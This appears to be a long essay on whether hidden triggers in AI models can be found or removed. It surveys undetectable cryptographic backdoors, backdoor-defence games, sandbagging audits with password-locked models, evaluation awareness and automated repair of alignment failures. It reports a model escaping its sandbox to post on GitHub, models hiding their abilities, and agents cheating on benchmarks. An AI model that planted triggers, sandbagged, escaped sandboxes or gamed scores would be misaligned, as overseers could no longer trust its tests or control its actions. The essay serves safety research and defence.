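Hubinger adds that a model's trigger could be something that may not exist. For example, a model might misbehave only when shown an odd perfect number. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and mathematicians don't know whether an odd one exists, so nobody can say whether the model has a flaw at all.

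### Backdoors that an examiner cannot find

The RSA-2048 model is a thought experiment, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that someone can build classifiers with a similar property. A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger planted deliberately. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests would miss the backdoor, because applications that trigger it almost never turn up by chance.

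They describe two ways to do this. One uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The classifier treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it works normally. The other method changes only the random numbers that the training procedure starts from.

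| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers covered | Any | Two types of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| An examiner who can only run the classifier | Cannot find any input on which it differs from the original | Cannot tell whether it has a backdoor |
| An examiner who can also read it | May notice the signature check, but still cannot find such an input | Still cannot tell, even with the training data and the random numbers |
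| An examiner who has seen one altered input | Gets no help in altering another | Can alter any other input in the same way |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about hidden groups in random networks, are hard |

"Cannot" here means that no method succeeds in a feasible time if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Most of modern cryptography assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers also assume that some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and they use these problems to design ciphers that should withstand quantum computers. No one has proved these assumptions, but refuting them would be a major event.

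The signature backdoor is the closest real counterpart to the RSA-2048 model. An examiner who recognises the signature check knows that the classifier has a flaw and what triggers it, but can't produce an example. With the random-number backdoor, an examiner has no reason even to suspect a flaw. It illustrates Leike's warning that a malicious AI could plant a weakness just by controlling the randomness in training.

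The random-number theorem covers much simpler systems than today's language models. In these simpler networks the first layer keeps its random weights, whereas developers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They did show that anyone can rebuild a network so that it gives the same answers but does not change under further training by the standard method, so a signature backdoor can survive a client's attempt to train it away.

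A client can sometimes prevent a backdoor they could not detect. They could supply the random numbers and require a proof that the company had followed the agreed training procedure, which would rule out the random-number backdoor. Producing the proof would take the company considerably more work than the training itself, and the method doesn't help a client who also needs the company to decide how to train the network.

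### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to find a trigger in advance if a monitor can recognise it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this possibility at the Alignment Research Center, using a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function, which answers yes or no to each input, and says how likely each input is.
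2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the clean one on at most a small share of inputs, ε.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The attacker must choose both functions from an agreed class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The trigger must also be random. Suppose every function in the class returns yes for exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose a clean function that returns yes for the trigger and a backdoored function that returns yes for some other input. In both cases the defender would see a function that returns yes for one arbitrary input and no for the input being checked.

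With unlimited computing power, a defender can detect nearly all sufficiently rare backdoors. Detection becomes reliable when ε is far below 1/d, where d is the class's *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. If the VC dimension is 1,000, for example, the defender will almost always notice a backdoor that affects one input in a million.

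Rarer backdoors are easier to detect. To check whether an input is a trigger, the defender takes a sample of inputs small enough that it probably contains none of the altered ones. The defender uses the suspect function's outputs on that sample to predict what it should output on the input being checked, then repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the function's actual output differs from the majority prediction, the input is probably a trigger. When the backdoor is rarer, the defender can use larger samples and learn more from each.

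In general this method takes far too long, but it is feasible for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, and some classes have even faster defences. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives an answer at the end of each path. Suppose the tree has 1,000 paths and all inputs are equally likely. If a backdoored tree differs from the clean one on at most one input in a trillion, the two trees' paths for the trigger must together contain at least 40 questions, because each question at most halves the group of inputs that follow both. At least one of the paths therefore has 20 or more questions. In the clean tree, fewer than 0.1% of inputs take a path that long, so a defender who rejects any input that takes 20 or more questions will be right at least 99.9% of the time.

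But Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence works for all logic circuits of moderate size, if one-way functions exist and programs can be *obfuscated*, or rewritten so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs they came from. The attacker obfuscates a circuit that is correct everywhere except on the trigger. Even when the defender has the circuit and the trigger, no fast method does noticeably better than guessing. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the encouraging results for simple classes may not apply to them.

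### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People can wash germs off their hands without first checking whether any are there. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) ask in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* whether backdoors can be removed in a similar way.

The starting point is an older idea for correcting programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, starting again from zero at a million, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To work out 37 + 45, a user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for 37 + 20, 45 − 20, and the sum of the two results. If all three answers are right, the final one is 82. At least one of the three is wrong about 39% of the time, so the user repeats the process with new random numbers. After 301 rounds, the most common final answer will be wrong less than once in 10,000 times, even though the user never learns which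 questions the program gets wrong.

The same approach works for some learned models. Suppose the true price of a flat rises in a straight line with its floor area, and someone has planted a backdoor that makes a model value one 100 m² flat at only $100,000. The defender has the model value two randomly chosen flats instead. If it values one of 50 m² at $150,000 and one of 80 m² at $240,000, the line through those two points gives $300,000 for the 100 m² flat. An attacker can corrupt the model's values for that flat and all similar ones, but corrupting the values of a large share of flats would spoil the model's overall accuracy, which the defender can test. To guard against the occasional corrupted value, the defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median estimate.

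With many features, the defender has to choose each pair of points so that both lie on a line with the suspect input, while each on its own still looks like an ordinary random input. The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of features, whereas learning the prices from scratch would take at least as many examples as there are features. Small errors do grow, though, and in the basic method they grow by a factor roughly proportional to the number of features. Goldwasser and colleagues also give methods for more complicated formulas and for yes-or-no rules that resemble shallow decision trees.

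All these methods require the true answers to follow a simple, known pattern. The defender must assume this or test it separately, and nobody has such a formula for good medical advice or honest behaviour. The method must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the client could discard the suspect model and train another. The results therefore don't provide a way to clean a language model.

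These examples do refute the general claim that finding a flaw is easier than producing a system without one. If a model that predicts prices has a signature backdoor, no examiner can feasibly produce the input that triggers it, but a defender who knows that prices follow a straight line can still get correct predictions from the model. The defender has the advantage because they don't need to know where the flaw is. A cruder defense for the RSA-2048 model would be a filter that deletes every number longer than 300 digits. This would keep factors written in digits from reaching the model, and it doesn't require factoring anything. However, it would also prevent the model from doing some legitimate mathematics, and it would miss factors spelled out in words.

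### Describing the trigger instead of producing it

Christiano himself responded by making the breaker's task easier. The breaker may submit the description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" instead of writing the input itself. Hubinger calls such a description a *pseudo-input*. An overseer then judges how likely the model is to misbehave on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model accordingly.

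Christiano set two conditions for this. The breaker must be able to find a bad description easily whenever one exists, and a well-behaved model must be able to pass every test fairly easily. The second condition excludes descriptions such as "whatever inputs would make the model want to kill everyone", because even a good model might fail on those. Hubinger would allow such descriptions but weight each one by how likely it is to come true.

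The overseer has no example to run, so judging the model's response requires some understanding of how the model works inside. Hubinger hopes that an overseer built from copies of the model, with more time and human help, would know about any condition the model was using. He also admits that the model may be able to mislead the overseer's tools. A reader objected that even with this help the breaker has to think of the right description, while the model only has to detect the condition when it occurs.

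Testers could also simulate the trigger. If they can find the part of a model that compares a product with RSA-2048, they can replace the stored number in a copy with 15 and enter 3 and 5. Or they can force the result of the comparison to "yes" and see what the copy does next. This would be convincing for a model as simple as Christiano's. In a real network, testers would first have to find the comparison, which obfuscation can make impossible. Forcing an internal signal may also put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may not count as a flaw.

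### Estimating the chance of a rare failure

Even if testers find no failures, they can also estimate how likely a model is to fail in use. In the simplest case, a model passes n tests and then faces m similar situations in use. If every failure rate was equally plausible before testing, the chance of at least one failure in use is m / (n + m + 1). After a million successful tests, this is about 0.1% for 1,000 uses and 50% for another million. Hubinger also considers a model that deliberately fails at random, in order to pass every test and then misbehave in use. If there are equally many tests and uses, and the model can't tell them apart, its chance of succeeding is at most 25%.

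Some methods can estimate probabilities that are too small for ordinary sampling. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center compared two ways to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular rare word. One searches for inputs that lead to the word and corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs. The other extrapolates from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. Both did better than plain sampling, but searching worked best. This is discouraging for estimating the risk from hidden triggers, because searching fails when nobody can produce the trigger.

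Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that they could forecast some rare bad behaviours in larger models across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Their forecasts extrapolate from the worst responses in the test. The method has nothing to extrapolate from if a model shows no sign of trouble until a precise condition is met.

Even a perfect estimate may measure the wrong probability. The RSA-2048 model's failure rate really is close to zero on inputs that testers can generate today, and training to lower it further would barely affect the model. Testers need to separate the chance that the factors appear from the chance that the model misbehaves if they do. If the factors have a 10% chance of becoming public while the model is in use, and the model is nearly certain to misbehave on seeing them, the risk is nearly 10%. Hubinger's overseer is supposed to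 supply the chance of misbehaviour given the factors, but neither of these experiments shows how to measure it for a condition that testers can't reproduce.

### A proposed trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no verifier can do all of the following:

- never certify a misaligned system
- certify every aligned system, with a guarantee that covers every possible input
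- finish in a time limited by a fixed power of the system's size

According to Agarwal, any two of the three properties are possible together, sometimes trivially. A verifier that rejects everything is very fast and never approves a misaligned system, and one that approves everything never rejects an aligned system. The claim that all three are impossible together would be a general version of the hidden-trigger problem, but it depends on incompatible assumptions.

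Agarwal assumes that alignment depends only on a system's outputs, but also that two networks can give identical outputs on every input while only one of them is aligned. These assumptions contradict each other, so no alignment standard can satisfy both. Agarwal's evidence for such pairs includes game-playing agents that learned to run to the end of a level, where the coin had always been, instead of learning to fetch the coin. But those agents behave differently from properly trained ones when someone moves the coin, so their outputs are not identical on every input.

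Another part of the argument holds that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and that two systems can agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. This is correct if the verifier can only run the system, but one that can also inspect the system's internals can sometimes do better. For example, if all the weights in a network's last layer are zero, the network gives the same output for every input, and a verifier can prove this quickly by checking those weights.

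Agarwal's hardness result, from the comparison with NP problems, makes verification impossible in general for systems that can run any program. It therefore conflicts with the claim that a verifier with unlimited time could certify every aligned system and no misaligned one. The theorem on undetectable backdoors is narrower, but it is better evidence about hidden triggers because it applies even when the examiner reads every weight.

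### Would ordinary training create such triggers?

In every proven case so far, an attacker plants the backdoor. Alignment researchers worry about hidden triggers mainly because of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well when it recognises that it is being trained and pursues other aims when it does not. Christiano and his co-authors studied backdoors as an analogy for this. They note that the analogy is imperfect because the trigger in their game is random, while a deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's design and training data. They also find defences based on learning unsatisfying, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

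They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, though a trained network may still be obfuscated in the looser sense that people can't figure out how it works. Defenders can also examine the whole training process and its data, an advantage that the game leaves out.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a firmer reason to doubt that training on examples would produce a cryptographic backdoor. Suppose an attacker can only label training examples according to a secret rule, and the model learns to recognise new triggers. The training procedure has then learned the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, training can't install it either.

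Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers. When the rule required the number in one secret position to be at least 512, the attacker's models reached 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists after training on 10,000 triggers. The defender's models, trained on equally many examples, reached 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models did no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but learned nothing that applied to new ones.

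The defender still needs examples of triggers. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of words that all had to appear in the input, and the defender used an existing search tool to find likely triggers. This worked well for sets of up to eight words, but with ten words most attempts failed even after 10,000 examples. Kaneko also limits the result to recovering a rule. Anyone can write down the rule of the RSA-2048 model, but knowing it doesn't help them produce an input that satisfies it. A capable model that already knows how to multiply might also adopt such a rule by reasoning, without having trained on an example of the trigger.

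Researchers disagree about whether a model would have a motive to do so. *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* argues that the standard training method systematically favours deceptive models once a model can plan and understands its training objective. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton replies that models will probably understand what their developers want before they acquire long-term goals of their own, and that this makes deception very unlikely. Both arguments depend on the order in which a model develops its abilities and goals, and neither theorem about backdoors addresses that order.

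Even a deceptive model would have little reason to choose the factors of RSA-2048 as its trigger, because it might wait forever. Hubinger mentions the date as a more practical sign that training is over. Testers can type a future date, but they can't supply a year of real future news. A model that looked for such news would be easier to test than one waiting for the factors, since invented news might fool it, but testers would need to know how much detail it checks.

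## Trained models: audits for hidden flaws and fixes for known ones

Most flaws don't depend on anything as exotic as the factors of RSA-2048, but a breaker who has only the written scheme may still miss them, because a flaw may depend on what the trained model has learned and on the inputs, tools and surroundings it encounters in use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of a model designed to work unaided for very long periods, the same model that disproved the unit distance conjecture. In one run, its task was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the task came from a public contest whose rules ask for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those rules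 instead. The model was running in a *sandbox*, a set of restrictions meant to block outside access. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted on GitHub. Earlier, less persistent models had given up.

OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not shown the kinds of unwanted behaviour that appeared during this internal use. The GitHub run was an evaluation of research skill, so it exposed the flaw by accident. A breaker who had read only a description of the training would have had to predict that the model would be this persistent, that it would receive conflicting instructions, and that its sandbox would have a hole.

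### Whom the missing knowledge hurts

OpenAI's tests weren't designed to detect this either, so the objection applies to builders as well as breakers. It is a bigger problem for builders when the dispute is over whether a scheme is sound, because a breaker then needs only one plausible way for it to fail, as in the ELK contest. A breaker who claims that a particular model *will* misbehave doesn't have that advantage.

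When neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends largely on the developer's rule for releasing the model. The builder loses if the developer holds the model back until there is convincing evidence of safety, but a developer who releases it unless someone demonstrates a flaw will decide against the breaker.

Once the model exists, a breaker can examine it instead of predicting how it will turn out. An *audit* is an investigation of whether a trained model has a harmful property that its ordinary behaviour does not show. The builder usually has an advantage here because they have the weights and training data, while an outsider may only be able to chat with the model.

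### Searching for a planted goal

Auditors of a real model never learn which flaws they missed. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a flaw into a model and another group tries to find it, so the findings can be checked against a known answer. In a game Anthropic ran in March 2025, Samuel Marks and his colleagues gave a model the aim of *reward hacking*, or exploiting faults in how its work is scored, and trained it to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three of them found it.

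Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, then gave the same game to an AI agent. The agent could chat with the model, examine its internal workings and search data. Single runs found the hidden aim only 13% of the time, because the agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings.

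That gain is smaller than it looks. If the runs were independent, just four would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Either the agents often missed the answer for the same reason, or the process that combined their findings sometimes overlooked a correct one.

The tools that mattered most for winning examined the model's internals or searched its training data, and outsiders rarely have access to either. The researchers also warn that they used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate may not carry over to other models.

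They built two further agents. One writes a test for a behaviour from a description, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations, looking for anything worrying. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read through many suspicious transcripts. These figures come from different tasks, so they don't measure how much a description helps.

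### A strong model posing as a weak one

The UK AI Security Institute studied *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. Developers often choose safeguards based on tests for dangerous abilities, so a model that sandbags could end up with too few. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models, two that sandbagged and three that didn't, and a blue team had to work out which ones sandbagged.

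One of the sandbagging models, code-named Cedar, was a large model that the red team had trained to imitate a much smaller one. It showed its full ability only when a password, a string of otherwise unused symbols, came before its instructions. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password but answered 8 without it, a mistake that a weak model could easily make. The other, Oak, underperformed only on computer-security puzzles. Its password was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the list of available tools. The red team also gave some models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

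In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours on the models. They had the weights, could change any prompt, and could use *probes*, simple programs that check a model's internal numerical values for signs of deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three benign models, and wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

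In the second phase they had another 80 hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers. Training on a single worked example raised Cedar's scores so much that they caught it. They still classified only two of the five correctly, partly because they lacked time. They didn't try this training on the security puzzles, where later analysis suggests it would have exposed Oak.

Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct example from a test restored both sandbagging models to full performance on that test. The same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to measure true ability can train every model this way without deciding which ones are sandbagging. This resembles the defence that corrected a model's house prices without locating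 the backdoor. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags for its own reasons may be harder to unlock than one with a password. They also had only one blue team, which is too few to estimate how often such audits succeed.

Auditors do better when a model does not try to hide its flaws. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit methods on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of the two models that were not saboteurs.

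### Which kinds of access help

A single game can't show whether a tool works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to audit. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

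An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examined each one and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The table shows how often it succeeded when it had one tool besides ordinary conversation.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
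| A helper that supplies many different first words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal values that push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that examine or alter the internals helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, and did little or made matters worse with the others. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that internal tools and data search were key, but the difference may come from how the models were made. The March 2025 game inspired the method of training on invented documents, and internal tools worked best on models trained that way. *AuditBench* also didn't let its agent search the training data. In the sandbagging game, being able to train the model helped most. The value of each kind of access therefore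 depends on the flaw and how it got there, and an auditor of a real model doesn't know either in advance.

Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22% for the hardest, although the planted behaviours were the same. A breaker who knew only that the developers had trained a model to flatter people could not tell which combination they had used.

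Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. One of their models became more and more excited as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for ordinary sycophancy. In another case, the model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. A tool gave a clue by pointing to the format of programming contests, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

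Even the better success rates somewhat overstate how easy it is to find flaws, because the benchmark has an answer key. In a real audit, someone would have to test each of the ten guesses. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit also depends on the model behaving the same way for auditors as for users. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, real use is the hidden trigger for its bad behaviour, so testers have to imitate real use convincingly.

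*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about where a transcript came from, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. If we pick one transcript of each kind at random, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives the test the higher score about 89% of the time. The weakest models do so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Among each of the three companies' closed models, the newest did best.

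The measurement shares a weakness with earlier ones. Every model tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as real, so part of the score reflects which AI wrote the transcripts. Li and colleagues correct for some of this. They also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether models wonder about it unprompted or act on it.

Models sometimes say, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its earlier models did. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of awareness of being tested, which the model did not always put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it examined, internal values differed to some degree between test prompts and real ones. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined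 to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model spoke of being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

It is harder to establish how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signals of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and little effect on other tests. This suggests that ordinary tests make the model look slightly safer than it is. But Anthropic points out that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. In that case, suppressing the suspicion would remove a safeguard that also works in real use.

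A more recent dispute concerns an OpenAI test that gives a model a very difficult or impossible task and the opportunity to go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation is contrived and that, in at least half of the runs, Astra's written reasoning considered how it would be graded. Astra also stayed within bounds in the runs where it wrote nothing about grading. This is some evidence of a real improvement, though Astra may have been aware of grading in those runs without writing about it. OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

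OpenAI has also tried to make its tests harder to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use records of real conversations to simulate how people will use a new model. The method gave informative estimates of how often four GPT-5 models would misbehave after release. For one of these models, GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions before seeing the outcome. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that GPT-5.2 took older evaluations for tests 99.7% of the time, but simulated conversations only 5.1% of the time, about the same as the 5.4% rate for real users' messages.

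This largely removes one difference between tests and use, at least for ordinary conversations. But simulations based on past use are likely to resemble it, and a model that can work for days and get out of its sandbox will reach situations that no earlier conversation contains.

### Repairs for failures that already have tests

After the GitHub incident and others like it, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model safer in use. The failures had been hard to anticipate, but once people had seen them, developers could measure them and train against them.

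*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies how well AI agents can fix ten known alignment failures in trained models.

| Failure | What the tests look for |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
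| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in material the model is processing |
| Power seeking | Acting covertly or harmfully to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating, under pressure, something the model knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not |
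| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance |

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour. It then saw the score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results but could not train the small model to copy answers from a stronger one.

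The score came from three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. If the untrained model behaves well in 60% of cases and the trained one in 80%, the method has closed half of the gap. They then took the geometric mean of these results, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 8% on another, the geometric mean is 20% and the ordinary average is 29%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, it scores zero. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

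The scores rose steadily for all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and in nearly all of Petri's open-ended conversations. But the repairs were partial. In two runs on sycophancy with the complete system, the best methods closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

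Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Giving an agent a human idea to start from made no clear difference to its results.

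Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see a score and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 equally good methods had normally distributed measurement errors, the luckiest would score about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Researchers at the leading companies, given more time and resources, might also have had better ideas. The agents' improvement over the untrained model is therefore much better established than their lead over people. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

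A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the reviewer. None of the winning methods came from a cheating attempt, but the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

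Other researchers had identified each failure before the design work began. Each agent's instructions defined the failure as a specific behaviour, named the benchmarks, and gave the untrained model's score on each. The study's researchers chose these failures partly because they could measure them, unlike problems such as eliciting latent knowledge. They write that without benchmarks the agents would "have nothing to hill-climb against", meaning no score to improve step by step. The paper's current title is narrower than an earlier one, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and describes the result better. The study shows that AI can be good at repairing flaws that people have already found and learned to measure, but it doesn't compare repairing flaws with finding them.

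The same approach may work on much stronger models. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. That version had received some initial alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally gives. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score in Petri's conversations to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after its full training, scored 72%. In this experiment, the researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested, because an agent might otherwise have raised the score by teaching the model to recognise Petri. The result covers only the ten chosen failures, and both the score that guided the work and the final measurement came from Petri.

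In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn about research that lacks such measurements. Much alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise. On these tasks, automated researchers may make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. The developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned the next system.

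Chen and colleagues suggest preparing for failures that nobody has seen yet by training a model to predict the new failures of each generation of AI from the training, abilities and known failures of earlier generations. Researchers could check its predictions against the records of past models. Developers could then build tests for the most likely failures before the next model exists, when a breaker knows least about it.
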